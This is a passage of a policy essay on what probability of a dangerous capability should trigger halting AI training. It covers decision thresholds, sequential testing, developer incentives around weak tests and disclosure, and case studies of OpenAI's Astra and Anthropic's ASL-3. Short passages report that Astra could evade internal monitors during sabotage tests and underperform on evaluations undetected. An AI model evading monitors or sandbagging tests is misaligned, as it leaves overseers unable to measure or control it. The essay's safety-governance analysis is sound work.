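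|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4% | 81% |
| A missed crossing costs 200 instead of 100 | 2% | 70% |
| The long halt lasts two years instead of one | 7% | 90% |
| The week of testing costs 10 instead of 1 | 14% | 66% |

Increasing the cost of a missed crossing lowers both boundaries, while increasing the cost of a false halt raises them. The boundaries move closer together as the cost of a test rises. They meet at 34% when a test costs about 29 units, and testing is then never worthwhile. The boundaries are harder to find when the panel can order many tests, but a computer can approximate them by working backwards from the last permitted test.

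More testing can be worthwhile even after the evidence meets the standard for a halt. Linköping University's *Meeting 13*, a set of teaching slides, asks what a court should do if it has passed its 98% threshold for conviction but thinks more evidence might change its mind. With the original costs, a panel that was 98% sure of a crossing should halt without another test, because even a negative result would leave the probability at 84%. After the first positive result in the earlier example, however, the panel is only 49% sure. If it tests for a second week and orders the year-long halt only after two positive results, the expected loss falls from 4.0 to 2.2 units. The loss falls only to about 3.3 units if half the false positives come from a flaw that both tests share.

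Wald's boundaries stay fixed because the method assumes that each new result is as informative as the last. Real testing tends to become less informative, since evaluators run the most useful tests first and later ones repeat the same weaknesses. *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021) finds a similar pattern when testers don't know the exact strength of the effect they are looking for. In a large class of such problems, the expected loss at a given probability never falls as time passes, so the range in which another test is worthwhile narrows. A panel that would order a first week of testing at a probability of 5% might therefore need a higher probability to order a fifth week.

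### A low standard to start and a higher one to extend

American courts already use two stages of interim orders. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) writes that a temporary restraining order requires less evidence than a preliminary injunction, lasts a shorter time, and can begin before the judge has heard the other side. Bray urges judges to use interim orders to learn, by setting time limits and revisiting their estimates as evidence arrives.

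Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for a government AI project. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, through a designated colleague. That person would send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, it would go to the board within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to extend the pause. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop production.

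The proposal makes sense for short halts, because an hour's halt costs almost nothing unless stopping has a large fixed cost. It also protects against danger that grows faster than a committee can meet. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee could use this power for sabotage, and suggests that staff might instead submit requests for rapid review, which would reduce that risk but be slower in an emergency.

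A charter should state both who must approve a halt of each length and what standard of proof applies, since a senior board could still extend a pause on weak evidence. With the costs in the example, staff could stop a run for a few hours on a reasoned suspicion, the panel could order a week of testing at a 4% probability of a crossing, and a year-long halt would require a 34% probability once no useful test remained.

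The higher standard for extending a halt should depend on the weeks still to come. Restarting cannot recover the first month of a halt, so losing that month is no reason to restart. An extension needs stronger evidence than the first period did if it will last longer, if it will cost more per week or if the panel will learn less from it.

### Endless renewal and early restarts

A series of short halts can become a long one without meeting the standard for a long one. Suppose a charter allows a halt to be renewed for a week if the probability of a crossing is at least 1%, and the panel's estimate stays at 5%. Every renewal passes, and after a year the expected loss from false halting is about 49 units. Letting training continue from the start would have had an expected loss of 5 units.

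Decision-makers at a second stage may also reuse the reasoning from the first. In the stapler case, the trial judge held a two-day hearing before replacing the restraining order with an injunction, but relied on his earlier analysis of the balance of harms. By then Hospital Products was in receivership. Posner upheld the injunction but noted that the balance might change if the injunction stayed in force for years. For each renewal, a charter could require a new estimate from people who did not order the original halt, and a named test or safeguard to be completed in the extra time.

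Overdue tests are harder to handle because the right choice depends on how much longer they will take. If the week ends without a result but the evaluators are sure to finish within another week, the panel should extend the halt, because the expected loss from that point is again 4.0 units, compared with 5 for restarting. If they have only a one-in-three chance of finishing in any given week, the average wait is three weeks and the expected loss is 6, so training should restart. Repeated delays are therefore a reason to end a halt, because they are evidence that the evaluators will miss the next deadline too.

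A fixed limit on the total length of a halt would prevent it from being renewed indefinitely, but could force a dangerous restart. At a 60% probability of a crossing, waiting ten weeks for the test result has an expected loss of about 17 units, while restarting without it has an expected loss of 60. The limit should therefore be longer when a crossing is more probable.

Pressure to restart can also lead engineers to remove the signs of a problem without solving it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behaviour can reinforce it, and would require a safety case before training resumes. If a halt expires automatically, the burden of proof falls instead on those who want to extend it. A charter that combined a required safety case with automatic expiry would need to specify what happens if the board cannot agree by the deadline. With the costs in the example, training should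 stay stopped if the latest estimate is above 34%, or if it is above 4% and a useful result is due within a week. Otherwise it should resume.

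## How the standard changes what developers do

A developer that knows from the charter what will stop a run can change which models it trains, how hard it looks for dangerous abilities and what it tells the panel. The rule F/(F + M) doesn't account for these changes because it takes the dispute as given.

### Kaplow's model of penalties

In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that courts should decide how much evidence to require by considering how the requirement affects people's behavior before any dispute. A penalty for polluting a river is useful mainly because it deters other firms from polluting. The risk of a mistaken penalty also discourages useful activity, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. For example, doctors who fear a wrongful malpractice verdict may turn away high-risk patients.

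*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) describes a sequence in which the government first sets the penalty, its enforcement effort and the strength of evidence it will require. People then learn whether the act open to them is harmful or benign and how much they would gain from it, and decide whether to act. The authorities bring some of those who act before a tribunal, which imposes the penalty if the evidence is strong enough. People act only if their gain would exceed the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught times the chance of being found liable times the size of the penalty.

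Suppose the government slightly lowers the standard of proof. In Kaplow's example, the expected penalty for a harmful act rises from 100 to 110, which deters people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act. If each harmful act does 300 of harm, deterring one benefits society by about 195, after subtracting the person's lost gain of about 105. The expected penalty for a benign act rises from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each benign act deterred. Whether the change helps depends on how many people considering each kind of act are close enough to the margin to change their minds. If it deters 5 harmful acts and 50 benign ones, society gains 975 and loses 550. If it deters the same 5 harmful acts but 100 benign ones, the loss is 1,100, and the government should not have lowered the standard.

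Kaplow also writes the rule as a likelihood ratio. A tribunal should impose the penalty when

likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss)/(Deterred × Gain).

Loss is the value lost when someone gives up a benign act, and Gain is the net benefit of deterring a harmful one. Chilled and Deterred measure how strongly each group responds to a higher expected penalty. The likelihood ratio needed for a halt also depends on the prior probability of a crossing. The prior doesn't appear in the penalty rule because the penalty is meant to influence people who have not yet acted, rather than to classify the person before the tribunal. The two rules can therefore set very different thresholds. Suppose Loss equals Gain and F equals M, so the halt rule requires a 50% probability of a crossing. If a higher expected penalty deters ten times as many harmful acts as it chills benign ones, a likelihood ratio just above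 0.1 is enough for the penalty. With a 20% prior, that ratio corresponds to a probability of about 2.4%.

### Halts as prevention and as penalty

When an authority licenses a nuclear plant or approves a drug, the decision itself prevents the harm, so Kaplow recommends weighting the probabilities by the costs, as F/(F + M) does, instead of using the penalty rule. A halt is mostly this kind of decision. But the prospect of a halt also acts like a penalty on a developer choosing its next project, just as the standard for approving drugs affects which drugs companies try to develop. For such mixed cases, Kaplow would add the benefits of prevention to those of deterrence and compare the total with the combined costs.

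Drafters can depart slightly from p* to influence developers' behaviour, because a small departure costs little in the disputes themselves. The hypothetical laboratory's charter should use 25% instead of 20% if the effect on developers' behaviour would be worth more than the additional loss of about $60 million per dispute. Only a much larger change in behaviour would justify a 50% standard.

### Whether to test

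Suppose a company trains models under an agreement with a panel like the laboratory's. The panel gives an untested model a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold. A test flags 80% of models that have crossed and 10% of those that have not, so it flags 24% of untested models overall. A positive result raises the probability of a crossing to 67%, and a negative one lowers it to 5%.

| Rule | Untested (20%) | Positive result (67%) | Negative result (5%) |
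|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of crossing by a preponderance | Continue | Halt | Continue |
| Proof of no crossing beyond a reasonable doubt | Halt | Halt | Continue |

Both rules lead to the same decisions once the company has run the test. They differ only when a model is untested, but that difference determines whether the company wants to test. Suppose any halt costs the company $1 billion. If halting requires proof of crossing, training continues on an untested model, so testing creates a 24% chance of a halt, an expected cost of $240 million. If continuing requires proof of no crossing, training halts on an untested model, so testing creates a 76% chance of continuing, an expected saving of $760 million.

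The test is valuable to everyone else under either rule. Suppose a false halt costs $10 billion (F) and a missed crossing costs $90 billion (M), which suits a 10% standard. The expected loss from an untested model is then $18 billion if training continues and $8 billion if it halts. Testing the model lowers the expected loss to $4.4 billion.

Self-interest might still lead the company to test under proof of crossing. Testing would prevent a missed crossing 16% of the time, so it would pay if a missed crossing cost the company itself more than $1.5 billion. Making developers legally liable for disasters would strengthen that motive, though only up to the amount they could pay.

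### What to disclose

A duty to publish test results can discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold unfavorable results. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure become equivalent under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless.

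Under proof of crossing, a company that must report everything is safest from a halt if it gathers no evidence. Under proof of no crossing, a lack of evidence stops the run, so the company has a reason to test even if it must report the result. It also has a reason to test repeatedly and report only favorable results. Suppose it secretly runs the test three times, with independent errors, and shows the panel one negative result. A model that has crossed will produce at least one negative 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single test. From that result, the panel puts the probability of a crossing at 5%, but it is really about 11%, which is above the 10% standard.

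In theory, a panel can get companies to disclose their results by assuming the worst about those that stay silent, since companies with good results would then quickly publish them. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that disclosure is often incomplete in practice, because sellers delay bad news or make it hard to find or understand.

Competition gives laboratories another reason to stay silent. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and a rival that may speed up its research if it hears about the capability. Suppose a warning is worth $10 million to the laboratory before costs, and the rival speeds up half the time. If the rival's speeding up would cost an ordinary laboratory $4 million and one with a valuable lead $12 million, their expected losses are $2 million and $6 million.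 The ordinary laboratory will therefore spend up to $8 million on preparing the warning, while the leader will spend only up to $4 million. As a result, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often.

In Ding's model, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but it can also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce that response. This is a reason to let developers report to the panel privately, although rivals would still learn something from a halt that became public.

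### Weak tests

The most obvious objection to putting the burden on developers is that it rewards tests that are likely to let training continue, even if they miss more crossings. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies may have incentives to make their evaluations insufficiently rigorous. In the example, a test with a 10% false-positive rate needs to detect only 60% of crossings for a negative result to meet the 10% standard. By choosing that test over the one that detects 80%, the company would raise its chance of continuing training from 76% to 80% but miss twice as many crossings.

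The developer could do better still if the panel misjudged the test. Suppose the panel believes that the test detects 80% of crossings and wrongly flags 10% of other models, but the true rates are 30% and 5%. The model passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the panel puts the probability of a crossing at 5%, when it is really 16%. A bad test that the panel trusts can be worse than no test, since the expected loss here is $13 billion, compared with $8 billion for halting the model untested.

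Requiring proof of crossing does not solve this problem. A company required to test under that rule would also prefer a test that missed most crossings, and it would not even have to persuade the panel that the test was any good.

### Useful research and very low standards

A very low halt probability can make testing pointless. If the standard were 1%, a negative result would leave the probability at 5%, so the run would stay halted. The company would need three independent negative results to continue, and if it had no realistic prospect of getting them, it would have no reason to run any tests.

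A low standard also affects which projects begin. Suppose companies can tell roughly in advance whether a project will cross the threshold. With a 10% standard and one test, a harmless project has a 10% chance of being halted, for an expected cost of $100 million. With a 1% standard and three tests, the chance rises to 27%, because any positive result halts the project, and the expected cost rises to about $270 million. For a project that will cross the threshold, the expected cost rises from $800 million to about $990 million.

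The lower standard therefore chills harmless projects worth between $100 million and $270 million to their companies, and deters dangerous ones worth between $800 million and $990 million. In Kaplow's terms, the choice of standard depends on how many projects fall in each range and how much society gains or loses from each. Counting only the companies' gains would understate the loss from chilling, since patients may gain more from a new vaccine than its developer does.

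The same figures show how a higher standard could produce more false halts. Raising the standard from 1% to 10% lowers the share of harmless projects that are falsely halted from 27% to 10%. But if companies responded by starting three times as many harmless projects, the total number of false halts would rise.

### Investment in safeguards

A company can also make a crossing less likely, perhaps by removing papers on dangerous pathogens from its training data. Suppose this cuts the chance of a crossing from 20% to 5%, but the panel cannot check whether the company has done it. If a positive test leads to a halt, a model that has crossed is 70 percentage points more likely to be halted than one that has not. Filtering the data then saves the company an average of $105 million in halt costs (0.15 × 0.7 × $1 billion).

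Caution doesn't lower a developer's chance of being halted if the panel halts every run or none, because the decision then doesn't depend on whether the model has crossed the threshold. A rule of halting in every dispute therefore removes this reward for caution.

If the panel can verify the filtering, it should lower its prior to 5%, which is below the 10% standard, so training may continue without a test. The company then has a reason not to test, since testing would create a 13.5% chance of a halt. But a test would cut the expected loss from $4.5 billion to about $1.9 billion, so the charter should require one.

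Under a charter that halts training for a crossing alone, the company gets no credit for safeguards that make a crossing less harmful, such as protection against theft. With a safety case, the company can get credit for them, but the panel has a harder judgment to make.

### Joining an agreement and staying in it

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how a regulator's standard affects which companies seek approval for a drug. A company applies only if its expected revenue covers the cost of the trials. A lax standard encourages companies to submit ineffective drugs, while a strict one deters them from submitting some effective ones. To choose the best standard, the regulator has to count the effective drugs that companies never submit as well as those it rejects.

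AI agreements have a worse selection problem, because a drug company that stays out cannot sell its drug, but an AI company outside the agreement can go on training. Suppose membership is worth $300 million to each company, perhaps because members can buy better chips, and a positive test leads to a halt. If a company expects to lose $100 million from halts when its model has not crossed and $800 million when it has, it will join only in the first case. The agreement would then mainly cover models that have not crossed, where it is least needed.

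An agreement that required proof of crossing but no testing would attract both companies, because neither would expect a halt, but it would achieve little. A better solution is to make membership more valuable. Benefits worth over $800 million would persuade the company with the dangerous model to join. They would have to exceed $1 billion to keep it in the agreement after a positive result, because a halt would then be certain.

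### What researchers have observed

These predictions come from models and invented numbers. Nobody appears to have measured how a halting standard changes an AI developer's behaviour, and the evidence from other fields is indirect. Kaplow cites studies of doctors avoiding risky patients and procedures as suggestive evidence of chilling. Hossain and colleagues find that the usual statistical threshold for approving drugs fits typical revenues in three drug markets. This makes their model more plausible but does not show that companies react to a change in the standard.

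AI companies' behavior is consistent with weak incentives to test models and disclose the results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that leading companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. Inexperience or haste could also explain these practices.

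Companies sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to the model. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has reported starting work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough, so developers do react to news of a rival's progress.

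### Independent tests of a required quality

If developers choose weak tests, the simplest remedy is to have someone else choose the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside auditors who set their own criteria and have deep access to confidential information. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use such information. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two are not yet feasible, so a panel cannot assume that an outside test is free of the developer's influence.

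Auditors need good incentives too. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways to pay private regulators: a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or an advance payment they must return if they miss wrongdoing. A bounty is attractive when unsafe behaviour is common, but regulators earn nothing from it once companies behave well. A bounty would also tempt a halting panel's testers to report doubtful crossings.

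A charter can also set a minimum quality for tests. It could require testers to show that a test detects the ability in at least 80% of models known to have it, which would exclude the 60% test in the example. It should also require companies to register each test before running it and report every result, so that they cannot report one negative and leave out two positives. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let developers redact sensitive information but not redact findings just because they are unfavourable.

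The minimum has to be achievable. If no existing test could meet it, requiring proof of no crossing would halt training for every model whose prior probability of crossing was above the standard, and companies would gain nothing by improving their tests a little.

### Adverse inference from missing evidence

When a court draws an adverse inference, it takes a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would have hurt that party. The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains a strong version. If a company disobeys a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets (A&O Shearman, *Update on product liability law*).

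A similar rule for halts would give developers much of the same incentive to test as a reversed burden of proof. Suppose the charter requires proof of a crossing by a preponderance of the evidence, but presumes a crossing if a company refuses a test that the panel has ordered. A company that refuses the test must then halt training, while one that takes it has a 76% chance of continuing. Unlike a requirement to prove that no crossing has occurred, this rule lets training of untested models continue until the panel has a reason to order a test.

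The presumption may be much stronger than the evidence justifies. Suppose 90% of companies whose models had crossed would refuse the test, and 30% of the others would refuse because they fear a false positive. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of a crossing from 20% to only 43%. If companies had no idea whether their models had crossed, a refusal would not be evidence of a crossing. In that case, the panel would be halting training to make other companies cooperate. That can be worthwhile, but the panel should not record the halt as a finding that the model had crossed. A company should also be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the test was unsafe or impossible to run.

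Adverse inference works only if the panel knows what to ask for, so it does not help with a secret test or a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to look for. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reports that employees and contracted evaluators of AI companies had no whistleblower protection, and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Whistleblower protection would give the panel a better chance of learning what evidence was missing.

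Fines for concealment would let drafters leave the halting standard close to p*. In Kaplow's basic model, raising a penalty and requiring stronger evidence to impose it can reduce chilling while keeping deterrence constant. A charter could therefore require clear proof before imposing a large fine for hiding a test result, but still halt training on much weaker evidence of a crossing.

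## The standards AI companies and treaty proposals use

Leading AI companies have published lists of the dangerous abilities that would make them restrict or stop their work, but they have not said how likely it must be that a model has one of these abilities before they act. Readers have to infer their standard of proof from the wording of their policies and their decisions. The most detailed public record comes from OpenAI, which suspected in August 2026 that its model Astra had crossed a cybersecurity threshold and concluded in September that it had.

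### From suspicion to confirmation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

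On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. The announcement the next day gave no test scores and no probability. OpenAI said it was pausing only those internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Eleven days later, some Astra training was running under the new controls, but OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of other jobs and its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

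OpenAI announced its conclusion on 1 September. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after the announcement, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

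Outside testers reported more mixed results. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's experts and Irregular may still agree about what Astra can do, since the threshold doesn't define how well protected a hardened system must be or how many systems count as "many".

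On 1 December, AISI published stronger support for OpenAI's conclusion. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. AISI said the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

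The 23 successes all involved the same network, so they are less informative than successes in 23 independent tests would be. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results fit the second route to Critical, a new attack on a well-protected target, better than the first, which requires success against many systems.

### What the framework required and what OpenAI paused

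When a model reaches Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause development at that threshold.

Whether a partial pause satisfied the rule depends on when the rule took effect. If it applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was at Critical, it took effect on 1 September. By then the company had new controls that it believed were sufficient, so the rule required no halt and the August pauses went further than necessary. If the rule applied from the moment Astra actually crossed into Critical, which may have been in early August or before, OpenAI should have stopped all development of the model until it had specified the controls, but some development continued.

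The framework doesn't settle which reading is right. One passage requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the controls, which it could do on paper in a day, but another requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning the revision, so it had to handle its first Critical model under the existing rule.

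OpenAI paused work when it was unsure whether Astra had crossed, then restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, when it was nearly certain that Astra had. It announced the crossing four days later. This order looks odd under a rule like the hypothetical laboratory's, where a crossing alone stops training.

Better safeguards could justify that order. Suppose further training of a model that has crossed would add $50 billion of expected harm, and a halt costs $10 billion in idle chips and delay whether or not the model has crossed. Missing a crossing then loses $40 billion more than halting (M), so p* is 20%. If new controls cut the harm to $8 billion, halting loses $2 billion more than continuing, even if it is certain that the model has crossed.

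This argument needs good evidence that the controls work, and most of the published evidence comes from OpenAI. Some of it is unfavourable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

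### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

OpenAI's phrase requires a form of proof of no crossing, since work without the new controls stops unless someone can rule out a crossing. It doesn't include a number for how certain they must be.

If a crossing counts as ruled out when its probability is below 5%, work stops at 5%, which is the best threshold when a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false halt. If the cutoff is 1%, the ratio is 99. Taken literally, "ruled out" means a probability of zero, and every run would have to stop because no test can reduce the probability that far. OpenAI evidently doesn't take it literally, since it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical and kept working.

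The costs help show when such a low standard makes sense. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose that continuing after a crossing brings a 1% chance of a $300 billion loss, and that a two-week pause would avert all of it. M is then $3 billion. If the pause idles only final training runs, which costs the $200 million estimated earlier, p* is about 6%. If it stops all research, which costs about $2 billion, p* is 40%. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a reasonable trigger for a narrow pause, such as the one OpenAI chose for Astra, but a poor one for stopping all of the company's research unless the possible harm is much greater.

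The difference between 5% and 1% also affects whether a developer can ever satisfy the standard. The system card reports that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when told to. In the earlier example of a model with a one-in-four chance of hiding its ability in every test, negative results could never lower the probability of a crossing below about 3.7%. A developer could therefore meet a 5% standard by running enough tests, but meeting a 1% standard would require another kind of evidence, such as results from retraining the model to reveal what it can do.

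A company can also rule out a crossing too easily. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model scores below preset marks on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical. The group can ask for deeper investigation, but the framework doesn't require it. If the automated tests are weak, the company could say it had ruled out a crossing when the probability of one was still 15% or 20%.

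### Why one confirmed crossing doesn't settle the standard

Astra turned out to have the ability that OpenAI suspected, but this doesn't vindicate the low standard, because many other standards would have led to the same outcome. If the evidence in early August implied a 70% probability of a crossing, for example, OpenAI would have paused work under a 5%, 25% or 50% standard. OpenAI has not published a probability, so outsiders can't tell which standards would have changed the result.

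A halt that proves correct is, if anything, weak evidence that the standard was demanding. If the probability of a crossing is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across disputes, about 53% of halts under a 5% standard involve a real crossing, compared with 75% under a 50% standard. A low standard is expected to produce many false halts, and it is worth having if the crossings it catches would do enough harm to outweigh those false halts.

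Suppose a developer uses a 5% standard in ten disputes, each with a 10% probability of a crossing. It pauses all ten times, and on average one of the models has crossed. The policy was right if the cost of a missed crossing (M) is more than nine times the cost of a false halt (F), and wrong if it is less. The developer can't learn either cost by confirming that one model crossed. The nine false halts matter just as much to whether the policy was right, though they would probably attract less attention once work resumed.

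The later tests also don't show exactly when Astra crossed the threshold. AISI tested the finished GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release version of its successor, while OpenAI's August decision concerned a model still in development, which may have been weaker. Anyone checking a halting standard against later events should therefore keep and test a copy of the model from when the dispute began.

### Adding safeguards is cheaper than halting

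Anthropic had faced a similar doubt more than a year earlier. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) said that Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models.

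The two companies used almost the same phrase for decisions with very different consequences. Anthropic made its model's weights harder to steal, blocked a narrow range of requests about weapons, and released the model the same day. A false alarm would have meant some unnecessary security work and a few wrongly refused questions, whereas a false halt delays everything the model would have done.

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory could spend $200 million on safeguards that would cut the extra loss from a missed crossing from $40 billion to $20 billion. If the probability of a crossing is p, the expected loss is $0.2 billion + p × $20 billion with the safeguards and p × $40 billion without them. The safeguards are worthwhile when p is above 1%. Halting loses $10 billion if there has been no crossing, so it becomes better than the safeguards only when p is above about 33%.

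The laboratory should therefore add safeguards when it cannot rule out a crossing, meaning its probability is above 1%, but halt only on much stronger evidence. Adding safeguards raises the probability needed to justify a halt from 20% to 33%, because a halt then prevents less harm. A laboratory whose charter used the same phrase for both steps would either add safeguards too late or halt too early.

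### How three companies word their rules

OpenAI's framework uses different standards of proof for different decisions. It applies to any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Work on new safeguards begins once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, which most readers would take to mean a probability above 50%. The decision that a model has crossed one is based on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

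It makes sense to require less evidence for testing than for a halt, for the same reason that a short pause can justify a lower standard than a long one. But "appears likely" is far too demanding a standard for work on safeguards if, as in the example, they are worthwhile at a 1% chance of a crossing. OpenAI acted earlier than that wording required when it tightened Astra's security because it could not rule out a crossing.

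Anthropic's 2025 policy was clearer about the burden of proof. After full testing, the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the next threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed it and add the required safeguards. "Unlikely" has no agreed number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the word for probabilities below 33%, which would have let Anthropic leave the safeguards off a model with a 20% chance of reaching the threshold. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 depended on whether it could clearly rule out the danger, which suggests a much lower figure.

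Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company sets an alert mark on its tests below the threshold that would indicate a dangerous ability, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches that threshold. If a model reaches the mark and existing safeguards might not be enough, the response may include pausing deployment or further development. Before general release of a model that has reached a threshold, a company body must decide that the safety case is adequate. The developer therefore has to justify release, but the framework doesn't specify how sure that body must be, or how probable a crossing must be before training stops.

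An alert mark set well below the threshold can have much the same effect as a low standard of proof. If a model that just reaches the mark has a 10% probability of having crossed the threshold, stopping at the mark is the same as stopping at a 10% probability. That probability depends on the accuracy of the test, so the company would have to recheck it whenever the test or the models changed.

### Promises to pause when rivals might not

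Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment when it revised its policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this could result in "a world that is less safe".

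The argument that rivals might continue training concerns the costs of a halt, not the strength of the evidence. If a halt would help careless rivals, p* is higher, as in the earlier example of a rival taking the lead. How much higher depends on how close the rivals are, how careful they are, and how long the halt lasts, so the argument alone doesn't show that every pause would do more harm than good.

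OpenAI's framework lets the company relax a safeguard if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release, judge that relaxing the safeguard won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. This sets a high standard of proof for the claim that a rival has made caution pointless. A halting rule could use the same condition and require a company that wants to continue training because of a rival to have evidence about that rival.

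In the summer of 2026, the companies' actions depended on more than these texts. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic later paused some of its riskier training anyway, although it had dropped its general promise to do so. A company can halt training without a written commitment, but then outsiders have no standard to hold it to.

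### Requiring proof of safety

Some proposals would make developers prove that their work is safe even if no one has raised an alarm. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The evidence could include a model's behaviour, its internal workings, how the developer trained it, and how well the developer could respond to an emergency.

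A limit on the risk of catastrophe can be converted into a limit on the probability of a crossing. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that a training run will cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that further training has a 1% chance of causing one if the model has crossed, and no chance if it has not. The run must then stop once the probability of a crossing exceeds 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. Safeguards that cut the chance of catastrophe after a crossing from 1% to 0.1% would raise this threshold to 10%, so developers would get credit for good safeguards.

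A fixed risk limit leaves out the cost of a false halt. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, assuming a halt would avert half the expected loss, the best halt probability was 17%, which corresponds to a risk limit of about 1 in 600. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would stop the run at a probability of 1%, which would be best only if a missed crossing cost 99 times as much as a false halt, instead of five times. Regulators can avoid this problem by working out the limit from both costs, but then no single limit would suit every kind of project.

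The regulator must also account for uncertainty about the risk itself. A requirement to be 90% sure that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 combines a limit on the risk with a standard of confidence, like the laws on confining dangerous people described earlier. Comparing the limit with the average risk would be simpler. A regulator who thought the risk was equally likely to be zero or 1 in 5,000 would treat it as 1 in 10,000.

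The supermajority vote in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal can lower the halt probability even if every board member applies the same standard. Suppose nine members put the probability of a crossing at 2%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and each votes to continue if their figure is below 10%. Five vote to continue, which is enough under a simple majority but not if the charter requires six.

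In effect, a supermajority lets a more worried member decide. This matters more the further the members disagree. If all nine said 8%, training would continue under either voting rule. Drafters who want more caution can get it more predictably by lowering the standard of proof. A supermajority is more useful as protection against a few members who want the project to continue whatever the evidence.

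### Limiting computing power instead

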